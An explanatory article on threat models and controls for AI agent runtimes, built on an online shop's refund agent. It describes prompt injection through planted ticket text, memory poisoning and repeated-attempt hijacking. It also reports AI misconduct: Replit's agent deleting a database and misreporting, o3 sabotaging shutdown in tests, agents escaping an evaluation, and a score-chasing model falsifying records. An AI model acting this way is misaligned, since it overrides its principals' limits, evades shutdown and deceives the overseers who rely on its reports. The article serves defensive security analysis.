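# Threat models for AI agent runtimes and the controls that fit hallucinating, prompt-injected, compromised and malicious agents

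## What is an agent runtime, and what does its threat model contain?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is an operation that another program carries out, such as a database query, a payment or a file edit, and a tool call is the model's structured request to run one. An agent can act on its own mistakes, while a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

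A model only turns text into more text. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. That software is the agent runtime. It holds the model's context (the text the model has before it at each step), passes on its tool calls, keeps its credentials and applies whatever rules there are. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a source-code audit of agent programs that people install on their own computers, divides the runtime into a prompt builder that assembles the context, a parser that reads the model's reply, a dispatcher that starts the chosen tool, a loader for add-on skills, a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate.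 These parts are ordinary code and can have ordinary bugs, but the runtime has unusual authority, which may include control of a company's payment account or everything on a user's machine.

### A shop's support agent

Consider an online shop that sells household goods and uses an agent to answer its support tickets. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What it does | Credential the runtime uses | Effect outside the model |
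|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Fetches a customer's message | Help-desk login | None |
| Look up an order | Fetches the items, price, address and payment status | Read access to the order database | None |
| Issue a refund | Returns up to 100 dollars to the buyer | Payment key | Money leaves the shop's account |
| Email a customer | Sends a message from the shop's address | Mailbox login | The message reaches an outsider, with whatever it discloses |
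| Edit a record | Changes the details of a customer or an order | Token for the customer database | The shop's data change |

The 100-dollar limit applies to each refund. A credential is a key, password or token that an outside system uses to recognise that a request has somebody's authority, and the runtime holds all five. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. Here it is the shop, and a support manager speaks for it, writes the agent's instructions and sets its limits. Customers are not principals of this agent, since they can ask for a refund but have no authority to grant one. If a customer writes in through her own AI assistant, she is that assistant's principal.

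All of this is plausible. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes tools a developer might give a model, such as one that looks up account details and another that issues refunds for lost orders.

### One refund, from text to money

A customer writes that a 38-dollar lamp arrived broken. The prompt builder combines the manager's standing instructions, the descriptions of the five tools and the ticket into a single text for the model. The model replies with a call to look up the order. The runtime runs the query and adds the result, which includes the price and delivery date, to the context. The model then replies with a second call, for a refund.

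That call is a few lines long. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its parts as an identifier, the name of the tool and an input, which here would be the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code runs the operation, or Anthropic's servers do for a few tools such as web search.

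Next the runtime reads the call. It can check that the tool exists and that the input has the right shape, a number where a number belongs. It can also check whether this particular refund is allowed, which is a separate matter. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime that makes the second check explicit, as a function

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

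where "state" is what the runtime knows about the session and "prompt" means asking a person or the host application to confirm. If the answer is deny, the tool never starts, and the model gets a message that the runtime refused its request. The model proposes and the runtime disposes.

Many runtimes leave that function out unless the developer adds it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three widely known toolkits for building agents (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let a developer choose which tools the model may use, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks the call if the check fails. In one test, Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain's normal dispatcher a fixed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to a stranger's account, and the change went through. Checking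 the call's format would not have stopped it, because the stranger's account number was well formed. The merchant was a mock-up and he tested no live service, so the finding concerns the defaults in particular versions of the code, and some developers build their own checks.

If the lamp refund passes, the dispatcher attaches the shop's payment key and sends the request to the payment provider. This is the step where the model's text takes effect outside the runtime. The provider receives only the key and the request, not the ticket or the model's reasoning. Because the key is valid and the request is well-formed, the provider refunds 38 dollars to the customer's card and sends back a confirmation. The runtime adds the confirmation to the context, matched to the call by its identifier, and runs the model again. The model may then call the email tool to tell the customer, and the loop continues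 until the model replies without a tool call.

An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model. NIST's request for evidence concentrates on agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and refunds and edited records are both changes of this kind. Disclosure is also an effect, because the shop cannot take back an email that contains another customer's home address, even though the email changes nothing in the shop's database. The two reading tools in this example have no effect of their own, but what they fetch stays in the context, and a later email can include it.

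### The parts of a threat model

NIST's glossary entry *threat modeling* defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of something such as a piece of data, an application or a whole environment. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces it to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough? A usable threat model for an agent runtime must identify what needs protection, who or what may cause harm, what that party can do, and which components the defence relies on.

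Security engineers sort what needs protection under three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. In the shop, this applies to customers' addresses, their order histories and the payment key. Integrity means that nobody changes or destroys information improperly. Improperly editing a delivery address violates integrity, and so does issuing a refund that nobody was owed, since the shop's accounts then record a debt that did not exist. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, InterPARES Trust's excerpt from the US government's 2004 standard, describes a loss of availability as a disruption of access to information or to an information system. A support desk that has stopped answering has lost availability even if all its records are correct. Jin and colleagues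 add another asset, the log of what the agent did. Without it, the shop cannot work out afterwards which call caused the damage.

A threat model for agents lists **who or what may cause harm**, which isn't always an attacker. NIST distinguishes attacks through data that the model reads or learns from, models with a planted backdoor, and models whose own behaviour threatens security with no tampering or attacker involved. Jin and colleagues similarly treat the model as "an unreliable decision-making component" that may misunderstand a policy or pick an unsafe action, rather than as a malicious party. Hallucinating, prompt-injected, compromised and malicious agents are four separate entries in this list, and a threat model that includes only "the agent might misbehave" is too vague to guide the choice of controls.

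Threat models for agents use similar vocabulary but differ in what they assume the attacker can do. Mellafe Zuvic's attacker "controls content, not code", so he can write an email, a support ticket or a web page but cannot alter the tools, the framework or the policy. *ToolFence* (2026), a proposal for checking tool calls, lets the attacker put any text into documents and tool results, but assumes he cannot alter the model, the controller that checks its calls, or the user's request. The assumption about the user's request suits a personal assistant, whose user is trusted. It suits a shop's support agent less well, because the request is a ticket that anyone with an email address can write. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime modelled on an operating system, gives the attacker more power, including control over the model's output. A control that stops Mellafe Zuvic's attacker may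 not stop this one, so a claim that a runtime is "secure against attack" means little unless we know what its designers assumed the attacker could do.

A threat model includes the components the defence relies on. In security, a component is "trusted" if the protection fails when the component fails, whether or not it deserves confidence. The full set is called the trusted computing base, and it tends to be larger than people expect. In *Agent libOS*, it includes the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage, the host operating system and the human operator when they approve something. A defence can also depend on components missing from its list. *AGATE* (2026), another runtime defence, lists its own decision-making core and records, but acknowledges that it also depends on parts of the surrounding software that intercept calls and deliver approvals.

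The written policy belongs on the list too. *AgentCap* (2026) claims that a proposed effect reaches a tool only if it satisfies the configured policy, but acknowledges that this cannot make up for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source. For example, if the shop's manager types a limit of 1,000 when she meant 100, the runtime will enforce 1,000.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, uses an invented scenario to show what can follow from trusting a component that nobody has examined. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets. It adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring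 agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Moving the agent across the trust boundary

A trust boundary is a point in the system where data or requests pass from something the defence does not rely on to something it does rely on. Zhang and colleagues found three important ones in OpenClaw, a popular agent that people install themselves: where user input enters the agent, where the agent passes work to its tools, and where it makes outbound network connections. For each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which code sits between the two. For the shop's refund tool, the data is the ticket text (by way of the model's output), the operation is the movement of money, and the code is the permission gate, if the runtime has one.

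Where to place the trust boundary depends on what one assumes about the agent, and that choice changes which controls count as protections.

Suppose first that the shop trusts the whole agent, as it would trust a clerk. The boundary then runs between the customer and the agent, and the threats are dishonest customers and outsiders who try to steal the payment key. The instruction "never refund more than 100 dollars" counts as a control, because the shop assumes that the agent follows instructions. Asking the agent whether a refund is justified counts as a check.

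If the model is untrusted and the runtime is trusted, the boundary moves to the point where the runtime reads the model's output. The sentence about 100 dollars is then only guidance, and the runtime's code has to enforce the limit with a comparison. The payment key must stay out of the context, since the model could repeat anything it can read. The model's statement that the manager has approved a refund can't authorise it by itself. *AGATE* states that a model's "verbal claim that an action is safe or approved is not a security ground". *AgentCap*, *ToolFence*, *Agent libOS* and Mellafe Zuvic all place the boundary here or very near it, so it is close to the standard assumption in this year's research on runtime defences.

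Mellafe Zuvic argues that the runtime need not know why a model has produced a bad call. A model misled by a planted sentence and a model with a backdoor in its weights both send a request, and the runtime refuses both under the same rule. The argument seems right for calls that the runtime checks. As he acknowledges, it does not cover what the agent writes to a customer. It also cannot cover a poisoned model file that runs its own code when the runtime loads it, because the attacker is then inside the component that was supposed to refuse the request. *Agent libOS* cautions that a refusal proves only that the runtime stopped one particular action, not that every other route was closed.

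So there is a third position, in which the runtime is untrusted as well. Zhang and colleagues give some reason to take it seriously. They collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone, and they note that in local agents of this type every part of the runtime has the full privileges of the whole, so a fault in one part is not contained. An attacker who controls the shop's runtime can skip the comparison with 100 dollars, however well it is written, and use the payment key directly. The limit would have to be enforced somewhere the attacker cannot reach, either by the payment provider or by a separate gateway that holds the key.

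## How do hallucinating, prompt-injected, compromised and malicious agents differ?

A refund limit protects a shop only if the cause of a bad refund cannot change or bypass the limit, so the shop needs to know which causes it is guarding against. The agent may be hallucinating, prompt-injected, compromised or malicious. Suppose that in each case the shop loses 90 dollars on a refund it did not owe.

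### Four causes of one wrong refund

A hallucinating agent causes harm by mistake, without any attacker involved. For example, a customer asks to return a rug she bought ten weeks ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the model invents a 90-day return period and refunds her. Strictly, a hallucination is a false statement that a model produces without any basis. Many agent errors are different, such as picking the wrong order from a list, so the broader term "faulty agent" is probably better.

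A prompt-injected agent is a non-malicious agent that follows instructions an attacker has placed in something it reads. This time the ticket about the rug ends with a line made to look like a note from the support manager, which says that refunds for this customer are approved and the order needs no check. The model receives the manager's real instructions and the ticket as one text and follows the false note, so the attacker only has to write an email.

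An agent is compromised when an attacker controls part of it (the model, memory, a tool, the runtime or a credential). Suppose the shop gets its order lookup tool from an outside supplier, and an attacker slips a modified version into an update. The tool now reports the attacker's own purchases as "returned, refund due". The model reasons correctly from this false record and pays him. If he had stolen the payment key instead, he could have paid himself without using the model.

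An agent is malicious if its owner or its own objective is hostile to those it deals with, and these two cases are quite different.

An agent can be malicious because its owner is hostile. For example, a man who wants 90 dollars tells his own assistant to claim falsely that his rug arrived torn. It writes the shop a polite ticket and attaches a generated photograph. The malicious agent here is the customer's, and the shop's agent works exactly as designed.

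In the other case, the owner is honest but the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues an objective its operator did not set. The shop had its model tuned on customer satisfaction scores, and the model now pursues high scores instead of correct decisions. It pays 90 dollars to a customer who sounds annoyed, and it records the rug as damaged so that the refund passes the shop's check. "Malicious" is an awkward word here, since the model need not feel any ill will. The case still belongs under this heading because the model works against the check, whereas an agent that merely gets the return period wrong does not also falsify the records.

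Mallah (2026) calls this a "synthetic insider threat" in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a policy organisation concerned with large-scale AI risks. Such an agent has legitimate access, so perimeter defences don't block it. It can gather data and credentials through individually permitted steps, and in principle it can learn what the monitoring detects and avoid triggering it. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 runs. Because the tests were staged, they show what a model can do but not how often a support agent would do anything similar.

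At least one large incident has now occurred outside a test environment. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents running two OpenAI models broke out of an internal evaluation, reached the open internet without human direction and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) adds that the test ran with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face faced hostile agents even though nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack.

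### Five criteria for telling them apart

Five properties of a failure determine which controls can work against it: whether someone causes it deliberately, what the attacker controls, whether the attacker can change approach when one stops working, whether the fault survives a restart, and whether the agent has a good state to return to. A restart here means a fresh session with an empty context but the same model, memory, tools and credentials.

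| Agent | Does anyone choose the failure? | What the attacker controls | Does the attacker adapt? | Does the fault survive a restart? | Is there a good state to return to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | No | There is no attacker | There is no attacker | A one-off slip does not; a tendency of the model does | Yes after a slip; a tendency needs a change of model, instructions or checks |
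| Prompt-injected | Yes, the author of the planted text | Some of what the agent reads | Yes, he rewrites the text | Only if the agent reads the text again or has saved it to memory | Yes, the context before the text came in |
| Compromised | Yes, the intruder | One or more parts of the agent | Yes, within what those parts allow | Usually, because the restart reloads the altered part | Yes, if a clean copy exists that predates the takeover |
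| Malicious, with a hostile owner | Yes, the owner | The whole agent | Yes | Yes, the owner simply starts it again | No |
| Malicious, with a misaligned model | No person does; the model's objective favours it | There is no outside attacker | Possibly, if the model can tell when someone is watching | Yes, the objective is in the model | Perhaps an earlier model, if someone can show that it lacked the objective |

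An attacker who chooses a harmful action can also adapt when it is blocked. A hallucinating agent that refunds a rug by accident won't look for another weakness after the shop fixes the first, but a person who planted an instruction in a ticket will. How often a check catches accidents therefore doesn't predict how well it will stop that person.

The restart column is the easiest to get wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways of restoring a service after a failure: recovery, restart or reboot, and corrective maintenance. Restarting the shop's agent clears a muddled context. It also clears an injected line, but the ticket containing that line is still in the help desk, and the agent may open it again. A restart does nothing about a poisoned order lookup. An operator who sees the agent behave normally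 for an hour after a restart therefore can't conclude that the problem is solved.

"Good state" in the last column refers to the agent. Putting the agent right doesn't bring the 90 dollars back.

An agent can also change from one kind to another. A prompt-injected agent becomes compromised if it follows an instruction to save a note in its long-term memory, because later sessions will load the attacker's text. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes such an attack on Google's Gemini, in which planted text entered the assistant's memory and influenced its answers weeks later. Persistence is a useful way to distinguish the two kinds, because ending a session removes the attacker's text from the context but not from memory, where somebody has to find it.

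The scheme also has a gap because it classifies agents one at a time. Mallah says that agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, produced new malware and hired people outside normal channels, although no single agent's designer had intended it. If he is right that such behaviour does not come from any one agent being compromised, classifying agents individually will not find the cause.

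### How published classifications divide the same ground

Engineers were classifying faults long before language models existed. Avižienis and colleagues define an error as a wrong state inside a system, and a fault as the cause of an error. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two options, and consider 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely.

Their most useful division here is by the objective of the people involved. Someone introduces a malicious fault to cause harm. Nonmalicious faults include mistakes, which people make unknowingly, and bad decisions, which people make deliberately without foreseeing the damage. Giving the wrong return period resembles a mistake. Deleting a folder because it is in the agent's way is closer to a bad decision, and checking the agent's facts would not have caught it.

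Avižienis and colleagues divide malicious faults into malicious logic, such as a Trojan horse or a virus, and intrusion attempts, which come from outside the system. The altered order lookup contains malicious logic, while the planted line in the ticket is an intrusion attempt. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that an outside attack usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that is typically introduced without malice. A prompt-injected agent therefore involves two faults, the attacker's text and the model's tendency to obey it. Deleting the ticket removes only the first, so another attacker can still exploit the second.

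The misaligned model fits this scheme badly. The scheme judges malice by human objectives, so the fault counts as nonmalicious because nobody at the shop or the model's developer meant any harm. Yet it resists correction as a malicious fault would. Avižienis and colleagues did expect some challenges to appear without warning as "emergent properties", and gave HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as their example.

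NIST's request for information divides risks into attacks through data, planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose own behaviour is a threat. Its examples of the last group are models that pursue misaligned objectives or show specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose.

These groups do not match the four kinds of agent. Prompt injection and poisoned training data share a group, although starting a new session may remove an injected prompt but never fixes poisoned training data. The group that covers misalignment may also include ordinary error, since its wording allows it, but both examples concern objectives. NIST deliberately leaves out two large areas. It excludes weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and so omits many ways of compromising a runtime. It also asks respondents not to send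 feedback on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which excludes much of the hostile-owner case, though one question covers how to manage interactions with other parties' agents. These exclusions are reasonable for a request about securing one's own agents, but an organization that used the three groups as a complete threat model would miss agents that work for malicious owners, such as a fraudster's assistant.

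Jin and colleagues make a simpler distinction between malicious actors and unreliable components, and they count the model as an unreliable component. A tool's provider can be either, since it may be "benign, compromised, misconfigured, or malicious". Because they classify the model this way, their system is not designed to stop a model that works against the rules. They also exclude a fully compromised host.

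In a 2024 series, the security company Trend Micro divided rogue AI into three categories similar to the four kinds of agent here: accidental, subverted and malicious. The subverted category includes AI affected by either poisoned training data or malicious prompts, while malicious rogues are built to attack.

The list of agent security risks that practitioners are most likely to encounter comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduced the ten entries in December 2025, and OWASP credits more than 100 experts with contributing. The entries describe techniques, weak points and consequences. OWASP does not sort them by whether the agent is hallucinating, prompt-injected, compromised or malicious, so the last column below is an interpretation based on the definitions and examples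 in Sotiropoulos's slides.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Kinds of agent that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal | Prompt-injected |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Prompt-injected, hallucinating |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have inherited | Prompt-injected, compromised |
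| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or plugin from outside carries hidden behaviour | Compromised |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Prompt-injected, hallucinating |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False content steers later sessions | Prompt-injected, then compromised |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Compromised; also an honest agent that deals with a malicious one |
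| 8. Cascading failures | One false output spreads through several agents | Any |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves harm because the agent sounds sure | Any |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Compromised, misaligned, arguably hallucinating |

The list is a good checklist of places to look, but it is less help in choosing a response. Sotiropoulos's example for the eighth entry is a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and sets off a chain of shutdowns. He gives the cause as "hallucination or injected alert". Operators can limit the spread without knowing which it was, but they need to know in order to stop it happening again.

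### Was the Replit deletion an error?

The tenth entry contains the case that is hardest to classify. In 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software for users, deleted a live production database. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent "hallucinated a self-generated maintenance task", ran the command that destroyed the data, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the loss. OWASP's launch post lists the case under rogue agents, among "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

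Sotiropoulos's use of "hallucinated" suggests error rather than misalignment. If the agent hallucinated the task, the deletion was a mistake, and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* treats the case as one with no adversary. The false answers are better evidence of misalignment, because an agent that hides a failure seems to have something to protect. But those answers could also be hallucinated. A model that can make up a maintenance task can also make up a status report, and maintenance tasks usually end with a report that all is well. Another of Sotiropoulos's slides cites OpenAI's finding that an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucination worse.

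Telling error from misalignment would take a pattern of behaviour across many runs. One could repeat the task and see whether false reports appear mainly when the truth would lead someone to stop the agent, or at random, including when the agent gains nothing from them. One could also vary whether the agent has reason to think anyone is checking. A single incident cannot show such a pattern, so error is the simpler explanation, though misalignment remains possible.

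OWASP's choice is easier to understand if its category is about behaviour. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's guide to the entry, defines rogue behaviour by how an agent acts once it has diverged, whatever caused the divergence. Replit's agent qualifies under that definition. But the definition also puts confused, hijacked and scheming agents under a single label, even though they need different fixes.

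### Cyera's count of damage without an attacker

If the Replit case was an error, there have been many like it. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 incidents in which autonomous AI systems harmed an organisation with no external attacker involved. Halamish and Tokarev write for the security company Cyera.

The 188 cases belong to a set of 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, drawn from 7,246 publicly reported records from September 2023 to May 2026. The sources included the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported AI harms), OECD trackers, the security press, AI safety research and online threads about failures in production. The researchers used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand.

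Halamish and Tokarev's largest group by impact is real-world damage, with 137 incidents. In 65 of these an agent deleted data or destroyed code, in 30 it interrupted a service or something physical, in 23 it silently corrupted records or results, and in 19 it lost or wasted money. A further 59 incidents involved weak access controls or agents that got around their restrictions, and 22 exposed data or secrets. Coding agents account for the great majority of the deletions, including the loss of the database of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software. Their general diagnosis is that agents put finishing the task ahead of the organisation's security. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this is a bad decision more often than a mistake.

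The figures need careful handling because the three groups add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. The study also describes the 188 both as cases without an attacker and as cases that touched corporate production systems, which are different properties. Some of the evidence is thin. Several examples are user complaints on GitHub, including one from a user who said that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between his accounts when he had asked it only to close a trading position. Another example, a leak of customer records at Sears, seems to have come from a database left open to the public, which is a fault in the system around an AI and hardly an agent's act.

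The count also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They connect the rise with the spread of coding agents, but more reporting would produce a similar curve. They think leaks and quiet permission changes go largely unreported, which is plausible and would make the true number higher.

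Cyera also has a commercial interest, since its products include data loss prevention and Agent Guardian, and it published its series on "helpful" agents that cause harm to accompany Agent Guardian's launch. That is a reason not to rely on the exact total or the implied comparison with attacks, but it doesn't make the cases false, and many come from public records. The collection does support the claim that agents destroy data and waste money without anyone's malice, often enough that a threat model covering only attackers is incomplete.

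### One log, several causes

Counts like this one depend on investigators deciding afterwards what went wrong, and investigators may revise their conclusions. This fits Avižienis and colleagues' definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

The shop's log for the rug shows that the agent read a ticket, looked up an order, requested a refund of 90 dollars and received a confirmation. The same four entries could come from a model that misremembered the returns policy, a ticket with a planted instruction, a tampered order lookup, a fraudster's assistant with a convincing story, or a model that gives refunds to get good ratings. If the log holds only tool calls, the shop cannot tell which of these caused the refund.

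More records would help rule out some explanations. The full text of the ticket would show a planted instruction, unless the attacker had put it in another document that the agent read. Comparing the lookup's answer with the order database would expose the doctored tool. A refund that appears in the payment provider's records but not in the shop's log suggests a stolen key. The fraudster's assistant leaves nothing odd in a single ticket, so the shop would have to compare claims across customers or with other shops. Misalignment also shows only across many tickets, for example if refunds rise whenever a satisfaction survey is attached. Mallah asks for logs of the agent's plans as well as its outputs, since outputs alone omit the steps that produced them. Such logs would help, but an attacker who controls the runtime may also control what gets logged.

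Public reports often give too little detail to show which kind of agent was involved. In June 2026, according to Help Net Security, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare statistics portal, including non-public files. The account fits either an agent that mistook an unlocked page for a public one or an agent that bypassed a barrier to finish the job. Surveys also obscure this difference. A poll of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, reported by Help Net Security, divides insider incidents into accidents by staff (43 per cent), deliberate abuse by staff (29 per cent) and AI or autonomous systems (28 per cent), so it separates accident from intent for people but not for machines. In the same poll, 79 per cent said that AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. This is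 the opinion of potential Trellix customers, but it is unsurprising.

The shop has to act before it is sure of the cause, and each cause calls for a different response. If the agent got the returns policy wrong, the manager corrects the instructions and adds a check on the purchase date. If someone planted a line in a ticket, the shop quarantines the ticket, searches for others like it and limits what a ticket can make the agent do. If a tool was doctored, the shop removes it, replaces every credential it could have read and rebuilds from a clean copy. If the cause is the fraudster, the shop's own agent needs no repair, so the shop refuses his claims and disputes the payments. If the model is misaligned, the shop has to take it out of service, because the model would only appear to follow a stricter instruction.

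Mistaking a break-in for an error does more harm than the reverse. A false alarm means the shop loses a day of service and replaces some keys needlessly. But if the shop misses a break-in and just restarts the agent, the attacker keeps the payment key, and the restart wipes the context that might have revealed the attack. After an unexplained refund, it is therefore safer to stop the agent, copy its context and memory, and then revoke its credentials at the payment provider before restarting it.

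## Why can a control that catches mistakes fail against an attacker?

After the refund for the ten-week-old rug, the shop's manager adds a short program that checks each refund request against the purchase date, the price and the delivery record before the refund goes out. She tests it on a batch of the agent's past mistakes, and it stops 95 per cent of them. That figure is a fair guide to how many future mistakes will get past the program, but a very poor guide to what happens when someone deliberately tries to get past it.

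### What a catch rate measures

If the agent makes errors at a rate p and the check catches a share c of them, a share p(1 − c) of all actions are errors that get through. With p = 0.5% and c = 95%, 10,000 refunds contain 50 errors, and 2.5 of them get through on average. The shop caps each refund at 100 dollars, so it loses at most 250 dollars on average, which it can reasonably accept.

The calculation assumes that future errors will resemble the ones on which the manager measured c. For a hallucinating agent this is plausible as long as the model, its instructions and the tickets stay much the same. Suppose the 5 per cent of errors that the program misses all involve orders shipped in two parcels, because it reads only one delivery record. The agent gets such an order wrong now and then. A fraudster who has noticed the gap orders two-parcel goods every time, and the program catches none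 of his claims. The 95 per cent was an average over the cases the manager measured, so it doesn't apply to someone who chooses his own cases. Raising c to 99 per cent would cut the accidental losses to a fifth, but it wouldn't stop the fraudster if the program still missed two-parcel orders.

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts the ordinary job of programming "Murphy's" computer with programming Satan's, which an intelligent enemy controls. On Murphy's computer, a program has to work despite random errors and mistakes, as Schneier explains in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001). Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

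One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while the central computer was busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, so that a machine could check the PIN by itself. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder replaced the account number on his own card with somebody else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. Scratches or wear would hardly ever change the number on a card into another customer's account number, so years of accidents might never have exposed the flaw.

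Anderson and Needham were writing about cryptographic protocols, in which computers identify each other by exchanging perhaps two to five messages. Even at that size, a serious error in one published protocol went unnoticed for 12 years, and one in another protocol, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for 17. The attacker they assume can alter any message on the network, which is far more than a customer with a support ticket can do, but an agent runtime is also far larger than a five-message protocol.

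### Repeated tries

An attacker who doesn't know where the gap is can keep trying. If each independent try succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − q)^k

For q = 2% and k = 100, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 87 per cent. It passes 50 per cent at the 35th try. A check ten times as good, with q = 0.2%, lowers the chance after 100 tries to 18 per cent, but 1,000 tries bring it back to about 87 per cent. If each try takes only one email, he can easily make that many. A rate limit helps because it reduces k.

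The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. A fixed program gives the same answer to the same request each time, so repeating a request gains the attacker nothing. A language model's output varies from run to run, so text that failed once may work later. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports tests of an agent running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models within the US government's standards agency, NIST. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an agent works on an honest task and meets data containing an attacker's instructions. The strongest attack that came with the suite succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK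 AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and measured them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings that they had not been designed for.

The model was the same in both measurements. The 11 per cent figure came from tests using old attacks, so a buyer would have been wrong to read it as the overall chance of a successful hijack.

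In a separate test, CAISI tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a hostile script. Average success rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. For q = 57%, the formula predicts practically 100 per cent. The actual figure was probably lower because the 57 per cent was an average of easy and hard targets, and all 25 tries failed against some of the hard ones. The formula should therefore be applied to one target at a time.

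These figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old, so 81 per cent is not an estimate for a current model. The vulnerability has persisted, however. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful hijack against each of 13 frontier models. Attack success rates differed sharply between the models, and CAISI's separate evaluation of DeepSeek's models found them easier to hijack than the leading American ones. A better model therefore lowers q, but no model in these tests reduced it to zero.

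### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A natural response is to add a second checker. If each of two checkers misses 5 per cent of bad refunds and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If the same requests fool both, they still miss 5 per cent together, and the shop has paid twice for one check. For cases in between, let φ be the correlation between their misses, with 0 for unrelated and 1 for identical. Two checkers that each miss a share m then miss together

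m² + φm(1 − m)

When the checkers are language models, φ is well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against one third if each had picked a wrong option at random. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so two accurate models from different companies are less independent than one might expect.

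Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this into a count. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes to which k correlated ones are equivalent:

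k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this comes to about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if they were independent. Adding judges hardly helps, because at this correlation the formula never exceeds 2.6 for any k. Human annotators disagreed about many of these items, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct, so some of the "errors" are debatable. A refund is usually a clearer case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of automated judge.

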